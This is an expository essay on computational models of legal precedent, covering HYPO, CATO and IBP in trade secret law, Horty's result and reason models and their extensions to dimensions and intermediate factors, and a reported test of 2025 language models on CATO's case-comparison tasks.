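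In *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, Aleven draws a different lesson from the memo results. CATO taught the skills one at a time with simple examples, and he concludes that students should face the full complexity from the start. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment did not distinguish between them.

### How IBP predicts an outcome

HYPO and CATO leave the user to judge who has the better argument. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley wanted a program that would make a prediction and explain it, and in 2003 they published IBP, short for issue-based prediction. IBP breaks a case into separate questions and compares precedents on each one. Rissland and David Skalak had already used legal rules in a similar way in CABARET, a program about tax deductions for home offices. Bench-Capon explains that a precedent can guide more cases this way, because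 differences that have nothing to do with the question at hand are ignored.

IBP works in four steps:

1. It finds which issues the factors raise. There are five: whether the information was valuable, whether the plaintiff kept it secret, whether the defendant used improper means, whether the parties had a confidential relationship, and whether the defendant used the information. Some factors bear on two issues. IBP ignores an issue if only weak factors raise it, that is, factors that barely change a side's chances of winning.
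2. It decides each issue. If all the factors on an issue favor the same side, that side wins the issue. If they conflict, IBP retrieves the precedents that contain the same factors on that issue and checks who won them.
3. It tries to explain away the exceptions. If most of the retrieved cases went to one side, IBP looks in each of the others for a knockout factor that the new case lacks. A knockout factor represents conduct that trade secret law clearly condemns or encourages, and it greatly raises the favored side's chances of winning. If IBP cannot account for every exception, it gives no answer on the issue.
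4. It combines the issues, using a structure from the *Restatement of Torts*. The information must be a trade secret, which means that it was valuable and the plaintiff kept it secret. The defendant must also have misappropriated it, either by using improper means or by using the information in breach of a confidential relationship.

Suppose the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4), the plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders (F10), and access to the information saved the defendant time (F8). F8 establishes two issues for the plaintiff, that the information was valuable and that the defendant used it, and F4 establishes a confidential relationship. Secrecy is in dispute because F4 favors the plaintiff and F10 favors the defendant. Suppose IBP finds five precedents with both factors, and the plaintiff won four. In the fifth, the plaintiff had also published the information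 (F27). If F27 counts as a knockout factor, it explains that loss, and IBP decides the secrecy issue for the plaintiff too. No factor raises improper means, but the plaintiff doesn't need that issue because she has established both the confidential relationship and the use of the information. IBP therefore predicts that she will win.

### How accurate the predictions were

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on 184 cases, most of them from CATO. According to Bench-Capon, it predicted 91.8 percent correctly and failed to give an answer in only one case. The best competitor, a program that learned rules from the data, scored 88 percent, and a simple statistical classifier called Naive Bayes scored 86.5 percent. Brüninghaus and Ashley report that IBP's advantage was statistically significant. They also ran IBP with parts removed and found that both the issue structure and the comparison with precedents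 contributed to its accuracy.

They turned the ranking methods of HYPO and CATO into predictors as well. CATO's method scored 77 percent and gave no answer in 22 cases. HYPO's method scored 67.9 percent and gave no answer in 50. But when HYPO's method did give an answer, it was right 93.3 percent of the time, so its weakness was how often it had nothing to say. IBP gained most of its advantage over HYPO by answering the cases in which the precedents were mixed. (The counts in Bench-Capon's table do not all add up to 184, so a difference of a point or so means little.)

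These scores depend on people reading the cases and ascribing the factors correctly. When SMILE, the text classifier described earlier, ascribed the factors instead, accuracy fell to about 70 percent.

Another reason for caution is that the factor descriptions came from decided cases. A judge who has made up her mind may describe the facts in a way that supports her decision, and an analyst who reads the opinion will pick up the factors she chose to mention. A lawyer who wants a prediction before trial does not have that opinion. Bench-Capon makes a related point about a program, reported in 2016, that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 percent accuracy. It used the published judgments because the applications and written arguments submitted beforehand were not available.

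Other researchers have not been able to repeat IBP's full test, because most of the case descriptions are not public. Tests of later programs used a subset of 32 cases. One of these programs, AGATHA, searches for a theory that explains the precedents and got 29 or 30 cases right, depending on its search method. IBP itself is easier to obtain. The documentation page *Issue-Based Prediction Basics* reports that Matthias Grabmair, who later extended IBP, agreed with Ashley to rebuild it as an open-source program called openlcbr.

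### Language models on CATO's tasks

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, which Grabmair and Ashley co-wrote, tests whether large language models can compare cases in the way CATO taught. The researchers generated pairs of cases, each with four CATO factors, and wrote a conventional program that applied fixed rules to find the correct answers. They gave the models the factors, and for the harder tasks also the rules and the hierarchy, so the models did not have to read any judicial opinions.

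There were three tasks, with 253 instances of each. In the first, the models had to list all the distinctions between two cases. In the second, they had to decide whether an arguer could emphasize a given distinction and whether the opponent could downplay it. In the third, they had to find every significant distinction, meaning every one that an arguer can emphasize and the opponent cannot downplay. An answer to the third task counted as correct only if the list was exactly right.

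All six models got every instance of the first task right. Their scores on the other two were much lower:

| Model | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3, non-reasoning version | 30% | 0% |

The scoring would account for some of the drop between the two columns. One instance in the paper has four distinctions, and a model that is right about each one 79 percent of the time would get all four right only about 38 percent of the time. The reasoning version of Qwen3 scored close to that, at 34 percent. But the same calculation gives about 72 percent for GPT-5, which scored 23. GPT-5 evidently did poorly at doing the whole analysis at once, in addition to making occasional mistakes about single distinctions.

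Some of the mistakes were small. For example, gpt-oss-120b classified identical products (F18) as a significant distinction because it failed to account for invasive techniques (F22) in the precedent, which also support misappropriation. These are the same two factors as in the example above, where the answer depends on how far up the hierarchy a substitute may be. The model's answer was wrong under the rules it had been given, but it would have been correct under Bench-Capon's version of CATO.

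The second column of the table is also somewhat uncertain. According to the paper, the models gave two yes-or-no answers and had to get both right, but the prompt in its appendix contains only one question, whether the distinction is significant. If the models answered only that question, a coin flip would have scored 50 percent, which makes 65 percent much less impressive.

The title refers to the finding that models used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (small units of text that a model produces) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. The researchers call this pattern consistent, but in their figures Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on wrong answers in both of the harder tasks. Even where the pattern holds, harder problems probably cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so it does not show that longer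 reasoning leads to mistakes. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3 suggests that reasoning helps a great deal.

All the models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what later ones can do. This task doesn't require a language model, because a conventional program that has the factors and the hierarchy gets every answer right by construction. Language models are more useful for reading the opinions and ascribing the factors, which such a program cannot do.

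### Why none of these programs says what a court must do

HYPO and CATO generate arguments, usually for both sides. A judge can learn from these arguments what each lawyer could say, but not whether the precedents require her to decide for one side.

IBP does pick a side, but it predicts the outcome rather than working out what precedent requires. In the example above, plaintiffs had won four of five similar cases and IBP could explain the fifth, which is a good reason to expect the new plaintiff to win. But the judge may not have to decide for her, because the new case may have some feature that none of the earlier courts weighed. Similarly, IBP's 15 or so errors in its test don't show that 15 courts ignored precedent, since some of those courts may have been free to decide either way.

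HYPO's comparisons go some way toward showing what a past decision requires. If the plaintiff won a precedent and the new case differs from it only in ways that help the plaintiff, the defendant has no distinction to offer. Bench-Capon notes that the court can decide such a case by an *a fortiori* argument (Latin for "with stronger reason"), because a plaintiff who won with a weaker case should also win with a stronger one. But HYPO would still let the defendant cite an equally on-point counterexample, and it has no rule for rejecting that reply.

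## Testing whether an outcome is forced: the result model and the reason model

Horty's two models each give a judge a definite test of whether a precedent binds her. The result model defines when a precedent binds by using the *a fortiori* argument. The reason model also takes account of the reason each court gave, so it settles more cases.

Prakken illustrates both with the same small set of trade secret disputes. Three factors favor the plaintiff: the defendant deceived her to get the secret, the defendant bribed one of her employees, and she took security measures. Three favor the defendant: the information was obtainable elsewhere, someone could reverse-engineer the product, and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders. There are two precedents and one new case:

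| | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception case | deceived, security measures | obtainable elsewhere, disclosed | Plaintiff |
| Bribery case | bribed | obtainable elsewhere, disclosed | Defendant |
| New case | bribed, security measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | ? |

### The result model

Let *X* be the fact situation of a precedent and *F* that of the new case. *X*ᵖ stands for the plaintiff's factors in *X* and *X*ᵈ for the defendant's, and likewise for *F*. The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". If the plaintiff won the precedent, she must also win the new case when

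*X*ᵖ ⊆ *F*ᵖ and *F*ᵈ ⊆ *X*ᵈ

In words, the new case has every plaintiff factor that the precedent had, and no defendant factor that the precedent lacked. The new plaintiff's case is then at least as strong as one that has already succeeded. For a precedent that the defendant won, the same test applies with the sides reversed. If no precedent meets the conditions for either side, the court may decide either way.

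The deception case therefore settles for the plaintiff every new case in which both deception and security measures favor her and no factors other than obtainability and disclosure favor the defendant. She must still win if the defendant also bribed an employee, or if she never disclosed the secret. The bribery case settles for the defendant every new case in which both obtainability and disclosure favor the defendant and no factor other than bribery favors the plaintiff.

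Neither precedent forces the outcome of Prakken's new case, so the court may decide for either side. The new case is weaker for the plaintiff than the deception case, because nobody deceived her and the product can be reverse-engineered. It is also weaker for the defendant than the bribery case, because the information could not be obtained elsewhere and the plaintiff took security measures.

Counting factors would not help. Horty and Bench-Capon point out in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012) that one factor may outweigh several, and that the number of factors partly depends on how the analyst divided up the facts.

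The test assumes that an extra factor for one side never weakens that side's case. Horty and Bench-Capon discuss a possible exception, in which wet weather is a reason not to go jogging but weather that is both hot and wet is a reason to go. They reply that "hot and wet" is a separate factor. This lets the test handle the exception, but only if whoever draws up the factor list notices such combinations in advance.

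HYPO let a defendant answer an *a fortiori* argument by citing an equally on-point precedent. In the result model, that reply has no force unless the defendant's precedent also meets the two conditions. If it does, both sides have an *a fortiori* argument in the same new case. The defendant's precedent must then have had every plaintiff factor in the plaintiff's precedent and no additional defendant factors, yet the plaintiff lost. The two precedents therefore contradicted each other before the new case arose. If the precedents are consistent, at most one side can have such an argument.

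### The reason model

Suppose the court in the deception case gave the defendant's deception as its reason for deciding for the plaintiff. It listed her security measures among the facts but did not rely on them. A later plaintiff who was also deceived but took no security measures will argue that the ruling covers her. Under the result model it does not, because her case is weaker than the earlier one.

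In the reason model, a precedent (*X*, *R*, *o*) consists of a fact situation, a reason and an outcome. The reason *R* is a set of factors that were present and favored the winner, and that the court held sufficient to outweigh all the factors favoring the other side. In the deception case, *R* contains only "deceived". In the bribery case, Prakken includes both of the defendant's factors in *R*.

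Each decision ranks some sets of factors above others. If the plaintiff won, a set *U* of defendant factors ranks below a set *V* of plaintiff factors, written *U* < *V*, when

*U* ⊆ *X*ᵈ and *R* ⊆ *V*

This means *U* contains only factors the defendant had in that case, and *V* contains at least the factors the court relied on. So after the deception case, "deceived" ranks above "obtainable elsewhere and disclosed", and above each of those factors alone. So does a larger set, such as "deceived and bribed". After the bribery case, "obtainable elsewhere and disclosed" ranks above "bribed".

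A case base is inconsistent if one precedent gives *U* < *V* and another gives *V* < *U* for the same two sets. The deception case and the bribery case are consistent with each other. But suppose a third court had decided for a defendant who deceived the plaintiff, because she had disclosed the secret. That court would have ranked disclosure above deception, while the court in the deception case ranked it below, so the case base would be inconsistent.

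To test whether the plaintiff must win a new case, imagine that the court decides for the defendant instead. Try every reason it could give, adding the imagined decision to the case base each time. If the case base becomes inconsistent whatever the reason, a win for the plaintiff is the forced outcome. (The test assumes that the case base was consistent to begin with. Canavotto, in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, explores a version that drops this assumption.)

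In Prakken's new case, a court could find for the plaintiff by ranking "bribed and security measures" above "reverse-engineerable and disclosed". This doesn't contradict the bribery case, because the court there relied partly on obtainability, which is absent here. A court could also find for the defendant by ranking them the other way. This doesn't contradict the deception case, because the court there relied on deception, which is also absent here. So the reason model leaves the new case undecided too.

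The single reason makes the deception case settle more fact situations. The plaintiff must now win whenever the defendant deceived her and has no factors in his favor other than obtainability and disclosure, whether or not she took security measures. The later plaintiff who was deceived but took no security measures therefore has to win. The rule covers 16 of the 64 fact situations that six factors allow, compared with 8 in the result model.

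Suppose the defendant deceived the plaintiff, but the information was obtainable elsewhere and the product is reverse-engineerable. The court may still decide for the defendant. Relying on obtainability alone would contradict the deception case, so the court's reason must include reverse-engineerability, which the earlier court never weighed. In the reason model, this is how a court distinguishes a precedent. If the court's whole reason is that the product is reverse-engineerable, that factor now ranks above deception, and later courts must respect this ranking as well as the earlier one.

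The fewer factors a court includes in its reason, the more cases its decision settles. A court that includes every factor in the winner's favor settles the fewest, and Horty proved that if every court does this, the reason model and the result model give the same answers in any consistent case base.

### Prakken's shortcut

Trying out every possible reason would be tedious. Prakken proved that nobody has to. Call either of the following a relevant difference between a precedent and a new case:

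- a factor in the precedent's reason that the new case lacks
- a factor against the precedent's outcome that the new case has and the precedent lacked

In a consistent case base, an outcome is forced exactly when some precedent with that outcome has no relevant difference from the new case. So it's enough to check the precedents one at a time for relevant differences. The result model works the same way, with all of the winner's factors counted as the reason.

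The first half of the proof assumes that the plaintiff won a precedent with no relevant difference from the new case. Every factor that now favors the defendant was present in the precedent, so the earlier court ranked them all below the reason for its decision. That reason is also present in the new case. A decision for the defendant, for any reason, would rank his reason above all the plaintiff's factors, including the earlier court's reason. This contradicts the precedent, so the plaintiff must win.

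Now suppose that the plaintiff must win. Then a decision for the defendant that relied on all the factors in his favor would clash with the case base. Since the existing precedents are consistent with each other, this decision must clash with a single precedent that the plaintiff won. Two decisions clash only if each court's reason was present in the other's case. So the precedent's reason is present in the new case, and all the defendant's factors in the new case were present in the precedent. The precedent therefore has no relevant difference from the new case.

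The second half works because the model never combines rankings from different precedents. Suppose we add a third precedent, in which bribery outweighed reverse-engineerability. The three decisions then form a chain. Deception ranks above obtainability and disclosure together, which rank above bribery, which ranks above reverse-engineerability. In the reason model, a case with just deception and reverse-engineerability is still undecided. Horty and Bench-Capon note that some earlier models do allow rankings to be chained, which would put deception above reverse-engineerability. Disallowing this seems safer for a theory of what binds a court, because no court compared those two factors, and the three courts that made the links may have disagreed about much else.

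When neither outcome is forced, the judge cannot use relevant differences to decide which precedent is closer. Prakken's new case differs from the deception case in lacking deception and having reverse-engineerability, and from the bribery case in lacking obtainability and having security measures. Prakken proved that in this situation, neither list of differences ever contains the other. The lists cannot even overlap, because a plaintiff factor is a relevant difference from a precedent the plaintiff won only if the new case lacks it, and from a precedent the defendant won only if the new case adds it. The reverse holds for defendant factors.

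### Rules with exceptions, or priorities among reasons

On the standard view of precedent, a court lays down a rule, and later courts may narrow it as long as the narrowed rule still supports the earlier outcomes. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty (2015) proved that this view permits the same decisions as the reason model.

Broughton's *Vertical precedents in formal models of precedential constraint* sets out Horty's formal version of the standard view. Whenever a precedent's reason was present in another case but the court there decided for the other side, the reason that court gave becomes an exception to the precedent's rule. A new decision is permitted if, after all these exceptions are added, every rule still applies to the case that introduced it.

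In the case above, deception favors the plaintiff, while obtainability and reverse-engineerability favor the defendant. The rule from the deception case is "if the defendant deceived the plaintiff, she wins". If the court decides for the defendant because of reverse-engineerability, the rule becomes "if the defendant deceived the plaintiff, she wins, unless the product is reverse-engineerable". That rule still supports the outcome of the deception case, so the decision is permitted. If the court relied on obtainability instead, the exception would be "unless the information was obtainable elsewhere". The information in the deception case was obtainable elsewhere, so the rule would no longer support the plaintiff's win there.

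The two theories agree because they fail in the same situation, where two decisions have opposite outcomes and each court's reason was present in the other's case. This is the only situation in which an exception stops a rule from applying to its own case, and the only one in which two decisions rank the same sets of factors in opposite orders. So a new decision would leave some rule unable to support its own case exactly when it would make the rankings inconsistent.

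Since both theories permit the same decisions, no record of what courts do could show which is right. Broughton reports that Horty prefers the reason model because he finds it more illuminating. In Horty's view, courts are building a shared priority ordering among reasons, piece by piece, as particular disputes come before them. So a low court that distinguishes a high court's precedent leaves the high court's ranking as it was and adds one of its own. (Broughton disputes that lower courts in the United States really have this freedom.)

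We can still speak of rules on Horty's view. Horty and Bench-Capon treat the court's reason as the condition of a defeasible rule, which applies unless a stronger reason defeats it. The rule "If the defendant deceived the plaintiff, she wins" can then stand unchanged, and reverse-engineerability may defeat it without being written into it as an exception.

### Outweighing opposing reasons or excluding them

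Horty built on Lamond's idea that a precedent records how the reasons balanced in one case, but Lamond described the content of a precedent differently. According to Horty and Bench-Capon, Lamond's precedents consist of the court's reason and a list of facts that were not enough to defeat it, and the list grows each time a court follows the precedent.

Suppose a court follows the deception case in a dispute where the only factor for the defendant is reverse-engineerability. Lamond's list now contains obtainability, disclosure and reverse-engineerability. A later case has deception on the plaintiff's side and both disclosure and reverse-engineerability on the defendant's. Both of the defendant's factors are on the list, so on Lamond's account the plaintiff apparently must win. The reason model leaves the outcome open, because no court has weighed those two factors together. Horty and Bench-Capon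 object that a list of single facts cannot represent the possibility that two factors defeat a reason together when neither would alone. The objection seems sound, since considerations may combine in this way.

Lamond also suggested that a precedent gives later courts a reason to disregard certain opposing considerations, not just to rank them lower. Legal philosophers use the term "protected reason" for a reason that supports an outcome and also excludes reasons against it. On this reading, when a defendant has deceived the plaintiff, the deception case prevents a court from basing a decision for him on obtainability, disclosure or both. Mullins (2020), in *Protected Reasons and Precedential Constraint*, shows that this account and the one based on priorities are equivalent in an important sense. In the running example, the court in the deception case never weighed reverse-engineerability,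 so that factor is neither outranked nor excluded. On both accounts, a later court can therefore base a decision on reverse-engineerability but not on obtainability.

The accounts do describe a reluctant judge's reasoning differently. Suppose she thinks the deception case was wrong because she considers deception minor and disclosure serious. If precedents set priorities, she has to reason as though deception were weightier than she believes. If they exclude reasons, she can keep her own view of the weights, because she can't decide on the basis of disclosure anyway. That may be easier for her, which matters if Alexander is right that judges can't reliably weigh reasons from the standpoint of a decision they reject.

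### Cases with several reasons or none

In their basic form, both models assume that every case has one clearly stated reason. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that this is a simplification. A judge may give several reasons, the judges in a majority may each give a different one, or there may be no general reason at all.

Adam Rigoni extended the reason model in 2015 to allow several rules in one case, as Prakken notes. This is different from putting more factors into one reason. Suppose the court in the deception case had said that deception and security measures were each enough for the plaintiff to win. Combining these into the single reason "deceived and security measures" would record only that the two were enough together. A later plaintiff who had taken security measures and disclosed the secret, but had not been deceived, would not be covered. If the two reasons are recorded separately,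 she has to win.

When the judges in a majority disagree about the reason, the combined version is more appropriate. If one relied on deception and another on security measures, both must accept that the two factors together outweighed the defendant's factors, and that may be all they agree on. If the court stated no reason, the cautious approach is also to include all the winner's factors in the reason, which gives the case the same force it has in the result model.

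### Distinguishing a precedent or reinterpreting it

Lawyers sometimes avoid a precedent by pointing to a fact that is missing from the new case, even though the earlier court did not rely on that fact. Suppose the defendant deceived the plaintiff, the information was obtainable elsewhere, and the plaintiff took no security measures. The reason model requires the court to decide for the plaintiff. But the court might say that the deception case covers only plaintiffs who were deceived and had also taken security measures.

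Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, calls this restrictive reinterpretation and gives an example from English law. Under the former doctrine of common employment, an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords, then the highest court, avoided it by reinterpreting precedents as applying only to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity.

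Formally, the later court replaces the reason *R* with a larger set of factors that were all present in the precedent. Mullins proves that this never makes a consistent case base inconsistent, and that it never frees a court from an outcome that the result model requires. But if a court could do this without limit, it could expand the reason in every precedent to include all of the winner's factors. The reason model would then collapse into the result model, and the reasons that earlier courts gave would make no difference.

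One response is to treat reinterpretation as ordinary distinguishing by counting the absence of security measures as a factor for the defendant. That seems natural in this example, but Mullins objects that it cannot work in general because the absence of a factor does not always favor the other side.

Horty calls the practice "negative distinguishing" and argues that it overrules the precedent without saying so, rather than distinguishing it. Distinguishing adds a ranking to the case base, whereas reinterpretation removes one, which in the example is the ranking of deception by itself above obtainability. Mullins agrees that reinterpretation is a kind of overruling, but a constrained one, because the precedent's facts and outcome stay in place. An ordinary overruling would remove the deception case entirely, but after the reinterpretation, a plaintiff who was deceived and also took security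 measures must still win against a defendant with only obtainability and disclosure on his side.

Lawyers disagree about when courts may legitimately narrow a precedent. According to Mullins, the American legal scholar Richard Re accepts a narrow reading if the precedent is ambiguous, but considers narrowing a clear one a partial overruling that needs special justification. Writers on English law tend to be more tolerant. Horty's position keeps the reason model intact, but courts do reinterpret precedents, including clear ones, and calling this overruling does not explain what limits it.

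Mullins suggests that the limits on reinterpreting precedents are mostly informal. Suppose a second court also decided for the plaintiff because of the deception, in a case where the defendant had also bribed her employee and she had disclosed the secret. A later court that wants to decide against a plaintiff who disclosed the secret and has only the deception in her favor would have to reinterpret both precedents, reading one as about deception with security measures and the other as about deception with bribery. No formal rule forbids this, but the obvious reading is that both courts meant what they said about deception.

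The reason model can also collapse into the result model without any reinterpretation. When Horty extended the reason model from factors to dimensions, which come in degrees, it permitted the same decisions as the result model. Horty (2020) describes this as a surprise in *Modifying the reason model* and proposes a change that keeps the two models distinct.

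## Allowing for degrees and for intermediate findings

The models described so far treat each factor as either present or absent, and they derive the outcome from the factors in one step. Real decisions are often less simple. A court may care how many people knew a secret, not just whether anyone did, and it may settle several smaller questions before deciding who wins.

### What a yes-or-no factor loses

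Suppose one plaintiff took security measures, told three outsiders her secret, and still won. Another took the same measures, told 300 outsiders, and lost. CATO's list describes both cases by the same two factors, security measures (F6) and disclosure to outsiders (F10), so the precedents seem to contradict each other. But the two courts may have agreed that telling three outsiders is acceptable and telling 300 is too many.

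If the first precedent is the only one, a new plaintiff who took the same security measures but told 300 outsiders would still have to win, because her case has the same factors as the one that succeeded. The modeler could split F10 into "disclosed to a few" and "disclosed to many", but would then have to pick a cut-off that no court has set.

A dimension represents degree with an ordered set of values, where moving along the order favors one side more and the other side less. The values need not be numbers. For example, Chroust (2025), in *From Cases to Decisions through ASP*, ranks a child's protests at bedtime from none to kicking and screaming.

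The result model is easy to extend to dimensions. A precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side on every dimension. With the two precedents above, a plaintiff with the same security measures must win if she told three outsiders or fewer and must lose if she told 300 or more. Any number in between leaves the case undecided. The case is also undecided if she told only two outsiders but had weaker security measures, because it is then weaker on one dimension than the precedent the plaintiff won.

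The test needs a value for every dimension in every case, which Prakken calls a genuine limitation. HYPO did not have this limitation because it left out dimensions that did not apply.

### Why Horty's reason model collapsed

The reason model is harder to extend. The usual example, which comes from Prakken and Sartor, asks whether someone who moved abroad for a while has changed his tax residence. The longer he stayed and the more of his income he earned there, the stronger the argument that he has. Suppose a taxpayer stayed abroad for 30 months, earned 60% of his income there and kept his house at home. The court held that his residence had changed, and gave as its reason that a stay of at least 18 months was enough. (I.e., the stay outweighed the house.)

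In *Reasoning with Dimensions and Magnitudes* (2019), Horty builds reasons out of magnitude factors. A magnitude factor has a reference value on a dimension and is present in every case whose value favors a given side at least as strongly as the reference value does. For example, "18 months or more" is a magnitude factor for a change of residence, and "24 months or less" is one against it.

Now a second taxpayer has stayed abroad for 24 months, earned 75% of his income there and kept his house. The ruling seems to cover him, but a court can still decide the other way by giving "24 months or less" as its reason. That reason did not apply in the precedent, where the stay lasted 30 months. The earlier court therefore did not rank it below any other reason, and the new decision does not contradict the precedent.

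A court can do this whenever the new case is weaker than the precedent on any dimension, however slightly. It takes the new value as its reference value, and the resulting reason cannot have been present in the precedent. If there are several precedents to avoid, it combines one such reason for each. A precedent therefore binds only when the new case is at least as strong on every dimension, which is the result model's test, and the 18-month ruling has no effect on later decisions.

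Either side can cite any value on a dimension. With ordinary factors, by contrast, weak evidence for the plaintiff is never a reason to decide for the defendant.

### Keeping the court's reason in force

Horty's 2019 answer was to restrict the reasons a court may give, in one of two ways. The first, separation, bars a court from relying on a dimension that an earlier rule already uses if that rule applies to the new case and supports the other side. The 18-month rule applies to the second taxpayer, so a court that wants to decide against him cannot cite the length of his stay. His income does not help the court either, because he earned 75% of it abroad, more than the 60% in the precedent. The court must therefore find that his residence changed. If he had earned only 50% abroad, the court could have relied on that.

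The other way is to allow only certain reference values, such as salient ones. If only whole years are salient, a court cannot use a stay of 25 months to avoid the 30-month precedent, because no whole year falls between them. It can still use a stay of 24 months, so the outcome depends on which values count as salient. Horty proved that when ordinary factors are translated into dimensions, either restriction can recover the results of the original reason model. According to Prakken, Horty's 2020 modification also avoids the problem with the second taxpayer.

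Rigoni (2018), in *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent*, instead gives each dimension a switching point, a value or range at which it stops favoring one side and starts favoring the other. For example, stays of 18 months or more might favor a change of residence, stays of six months or less might oppose it, and those in between might favor neither side. Nobody could then cite a 24-month stay as a reason against a change. Prakken later formalized this approach.

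Prakken objects that the side a value favors often depends on the rest of the case, so it is hard to specify in advance. Earning 60% of one's income abroad, for example, could be a reason to find a change of residence or a weakness that a long stay made up for. It is much less controversial that 70% favors a change more than 60% does. In his own model, the modeler specifies only which direction along each dimension favors which side. A court's rule sets minimum values on some or all dimensions, and a new case must be decided the same way if it is at least as favorable to the winning side as those values on every dimension the rule mentions.

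The table applies these models to the 30-month precedent. In each new case, the taxpayer stayed abroad for 24 months and kept his house, and only the share of income earned abroad varies.

| Model | What the modeler supplies besides the facts and the direction of each dimension | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result model | Nothing | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Horty's reason model, unrestricted | The court's reason | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
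| Horty's reason model, with separation | The court's reason | Change | Undecided | Undecided |
| Rigoni | The court's reason and a switching point for every dimension | Change | Change | Undecided |
| Prakken, rule covers every dimension | The court's minimum on every dimension (here 18 months, 60%, house kept) | Change | Undecided | Undecided |
| Prakken, rule covers only some dimensions | The court's minimum on the dimensions it mentioned (here 18 months) | Change | Change | Change |

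The last row shows a drawback of Prakken's simpler input. Once a court has said that 18 months is enough for a change, no later court can make an exception for a taxpayer who earned almost nothing abroad. A later court also cannot rule that earning 30% or less abroad is enough to prevent a change, because a taxpayer with a long stay and a small foreign income would then have to both win and lose. Prakken considers allowing exceptions based on dimensions outside the rule, but unless the model records which side a value favors, even an income share above 60% could count as an exception. He suggests letting modelers mark the side a value favors when they know it, and leaves the details to future work.

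He also says someone should check in realistic applications whether his model is easier to use, which is still an open question. Chroust's thesis reports several further limitations of Horty's dimensional reason model, proposes a simpler alternative, and compares the two on 20 constructed cases.

### Factors with magnitude

In *Lessons From Implementing Factors with Magnitude* (2018), Bench-Capon and Atkinson rebuilt CATO's analysis of trade secret law to find out how many of its factors need degrees. Only nine of the 26 needed a magnitude, and the other 17 worked well as yes-or-no factors. This is fewer than the *Restatement of Torts* might suggest, since it refers to "the extent" of the plaintiff's security measures and of outsiders' knowledge.

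In their program, a factor with magnitude has a degree between 0 and 1, and a threshold determines whether that degree is enough. They give the example of a defendant who was left alone in the plaintiff's office, searched the desk and photographed the drawings of a widget. The drawer was unlocked, so security measures get 0.6. The product is rather hard to reverse-engineer, so reverse-engineerability gets 0.3. With thresholds of 0.5, the plaintiff wins. If the court thinks reverse engineering would have been easier and raises its degree to 0.6, the defendant wins. If the court then raises the threshold for reverse-engineerability to 0.8, because someone who could easily have worked out the design would have had no need to steal it, the plaintiff wins again.

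So judges can disagree about both how easy reverse engineering was and how easy it has to be before it matters. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note that dissenting judges often contest each question separately. With yes-or-no factors, the modeler settles both when she decides whether F16 is present.

The program also gives weights to the purposes behind some factors, so it can balance, for example, dishonest methods against the ease of getting the information honestly. Bench-Capon and Atkinson object that Horty's and Rigoni's models capture thresholds but not such trade-offs. Prakken replies that those models determine what the precedents require, and that balancing belongs to the cases they leave open. I find this a convincing defense of the models, but it means they provide no method for deciding those cases.

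The drawback is that someone has to choose the numbers, because courts compare extents without putting figures on them. In their short companion paper, *Implementing Factors with Magnitude*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson report testing the program on the 32 public CATO cases and explain that they can set the threshold for reverse engineering wherever those decisions require. This flexibility means that a good fit with the same 32 cases is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

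### When intermediate findings bind

Allowing for degrees does not help with decisions that courts reach in stages. In trade secret law, a court might find that the plaintiff tried to keep her information secret before weighing that finding against other considerations. CATO used findings like these in arguments about which distinctions matter. Ilaria Canavotto and Horty developed a version of the reason model in which a court's decisions about those findings also bind later courts.

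Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), illustrate it with Jack and Jo, whose children now want ice cream. The parents agree on how the considerations fit together:

| Question | Reasons for yes | Reasons for no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the child tidy up the room? | Folded clothes, made the bed | Threw toys on the floor |
| Did the child behave at home? | Tidied up the room | Did not tidy up the room |
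| Did the child misbehave at school? | Was inattentive, interrupted the teacher | Turned in homework |
| Can the child have ice cream? | Behaved at home | Misbehaved at school |

Emma folded her clothes but threw her toys on the floor. She turned in her homework but was inattentive in class. Because Emma folded her clothes, Jo finds that she tidied up her room and therefore behaved at home. Jo also finds that Emma misbehaved at school, because she was inattentive. Jo lets her have ice cream anyway because she behaved at home.

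Each step sets a priority. Folding clothes outweighs throwing toys, being inattentive outweighs turning in homework, and behaving at home outweighs misbehaving at school. A later decision is permitted only if its own chain of steps contradicts none of these priorities.

Then Max asks Jack for ice cream. Max made his bed and interrupted his teacher, and none of the other basic factors is present. He therefore counts as having tidied up his room and behaved at home, but also as having misbehaved at school. To refuse him, Jack would have to rank misbehaving at school above behaving at home. That would contradict Jo's decision, so Jack must give Max the ice cream.

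Canavotto and Horty call removing the intermediate findings "flattening". Once flattened, Jo's decision is that folding clothes outweighs throwing toys and being inattentive. Jack could then refuse, because Max did not fold his clothes and nobody has weighed making a bed against interrupting a teacher.

Whether the hierarchy binds Jack depends on the details, though. If Max had also thrown his toys on the floor, Jack could decide that this outweighs making the bed, since Jo never considered that question. He could then find that Max did not behave at home, and refuse.

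### When the basic factors bind too much

Canavotto and Horty show that flattening can create constraints as well as lose them. Suppose Emma folded her clothes, turned in her homework and was inattentive in class. This time Jo finds that Emma behaved at school, because of the homework, and lets her have ice cream because she behaved at home. Flattening this decision creates the constraint that folding clothes outweighs being inattentive.

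Max also folded his clothes and was inattentive, but he did not turn in his homework. Under the flattened precedent, he must get ice cream. Under the hierarchical one, Jack may refuse, because Max misbehaved at school and, in this version of the story, Jo has never weighed that against good behavior at home.

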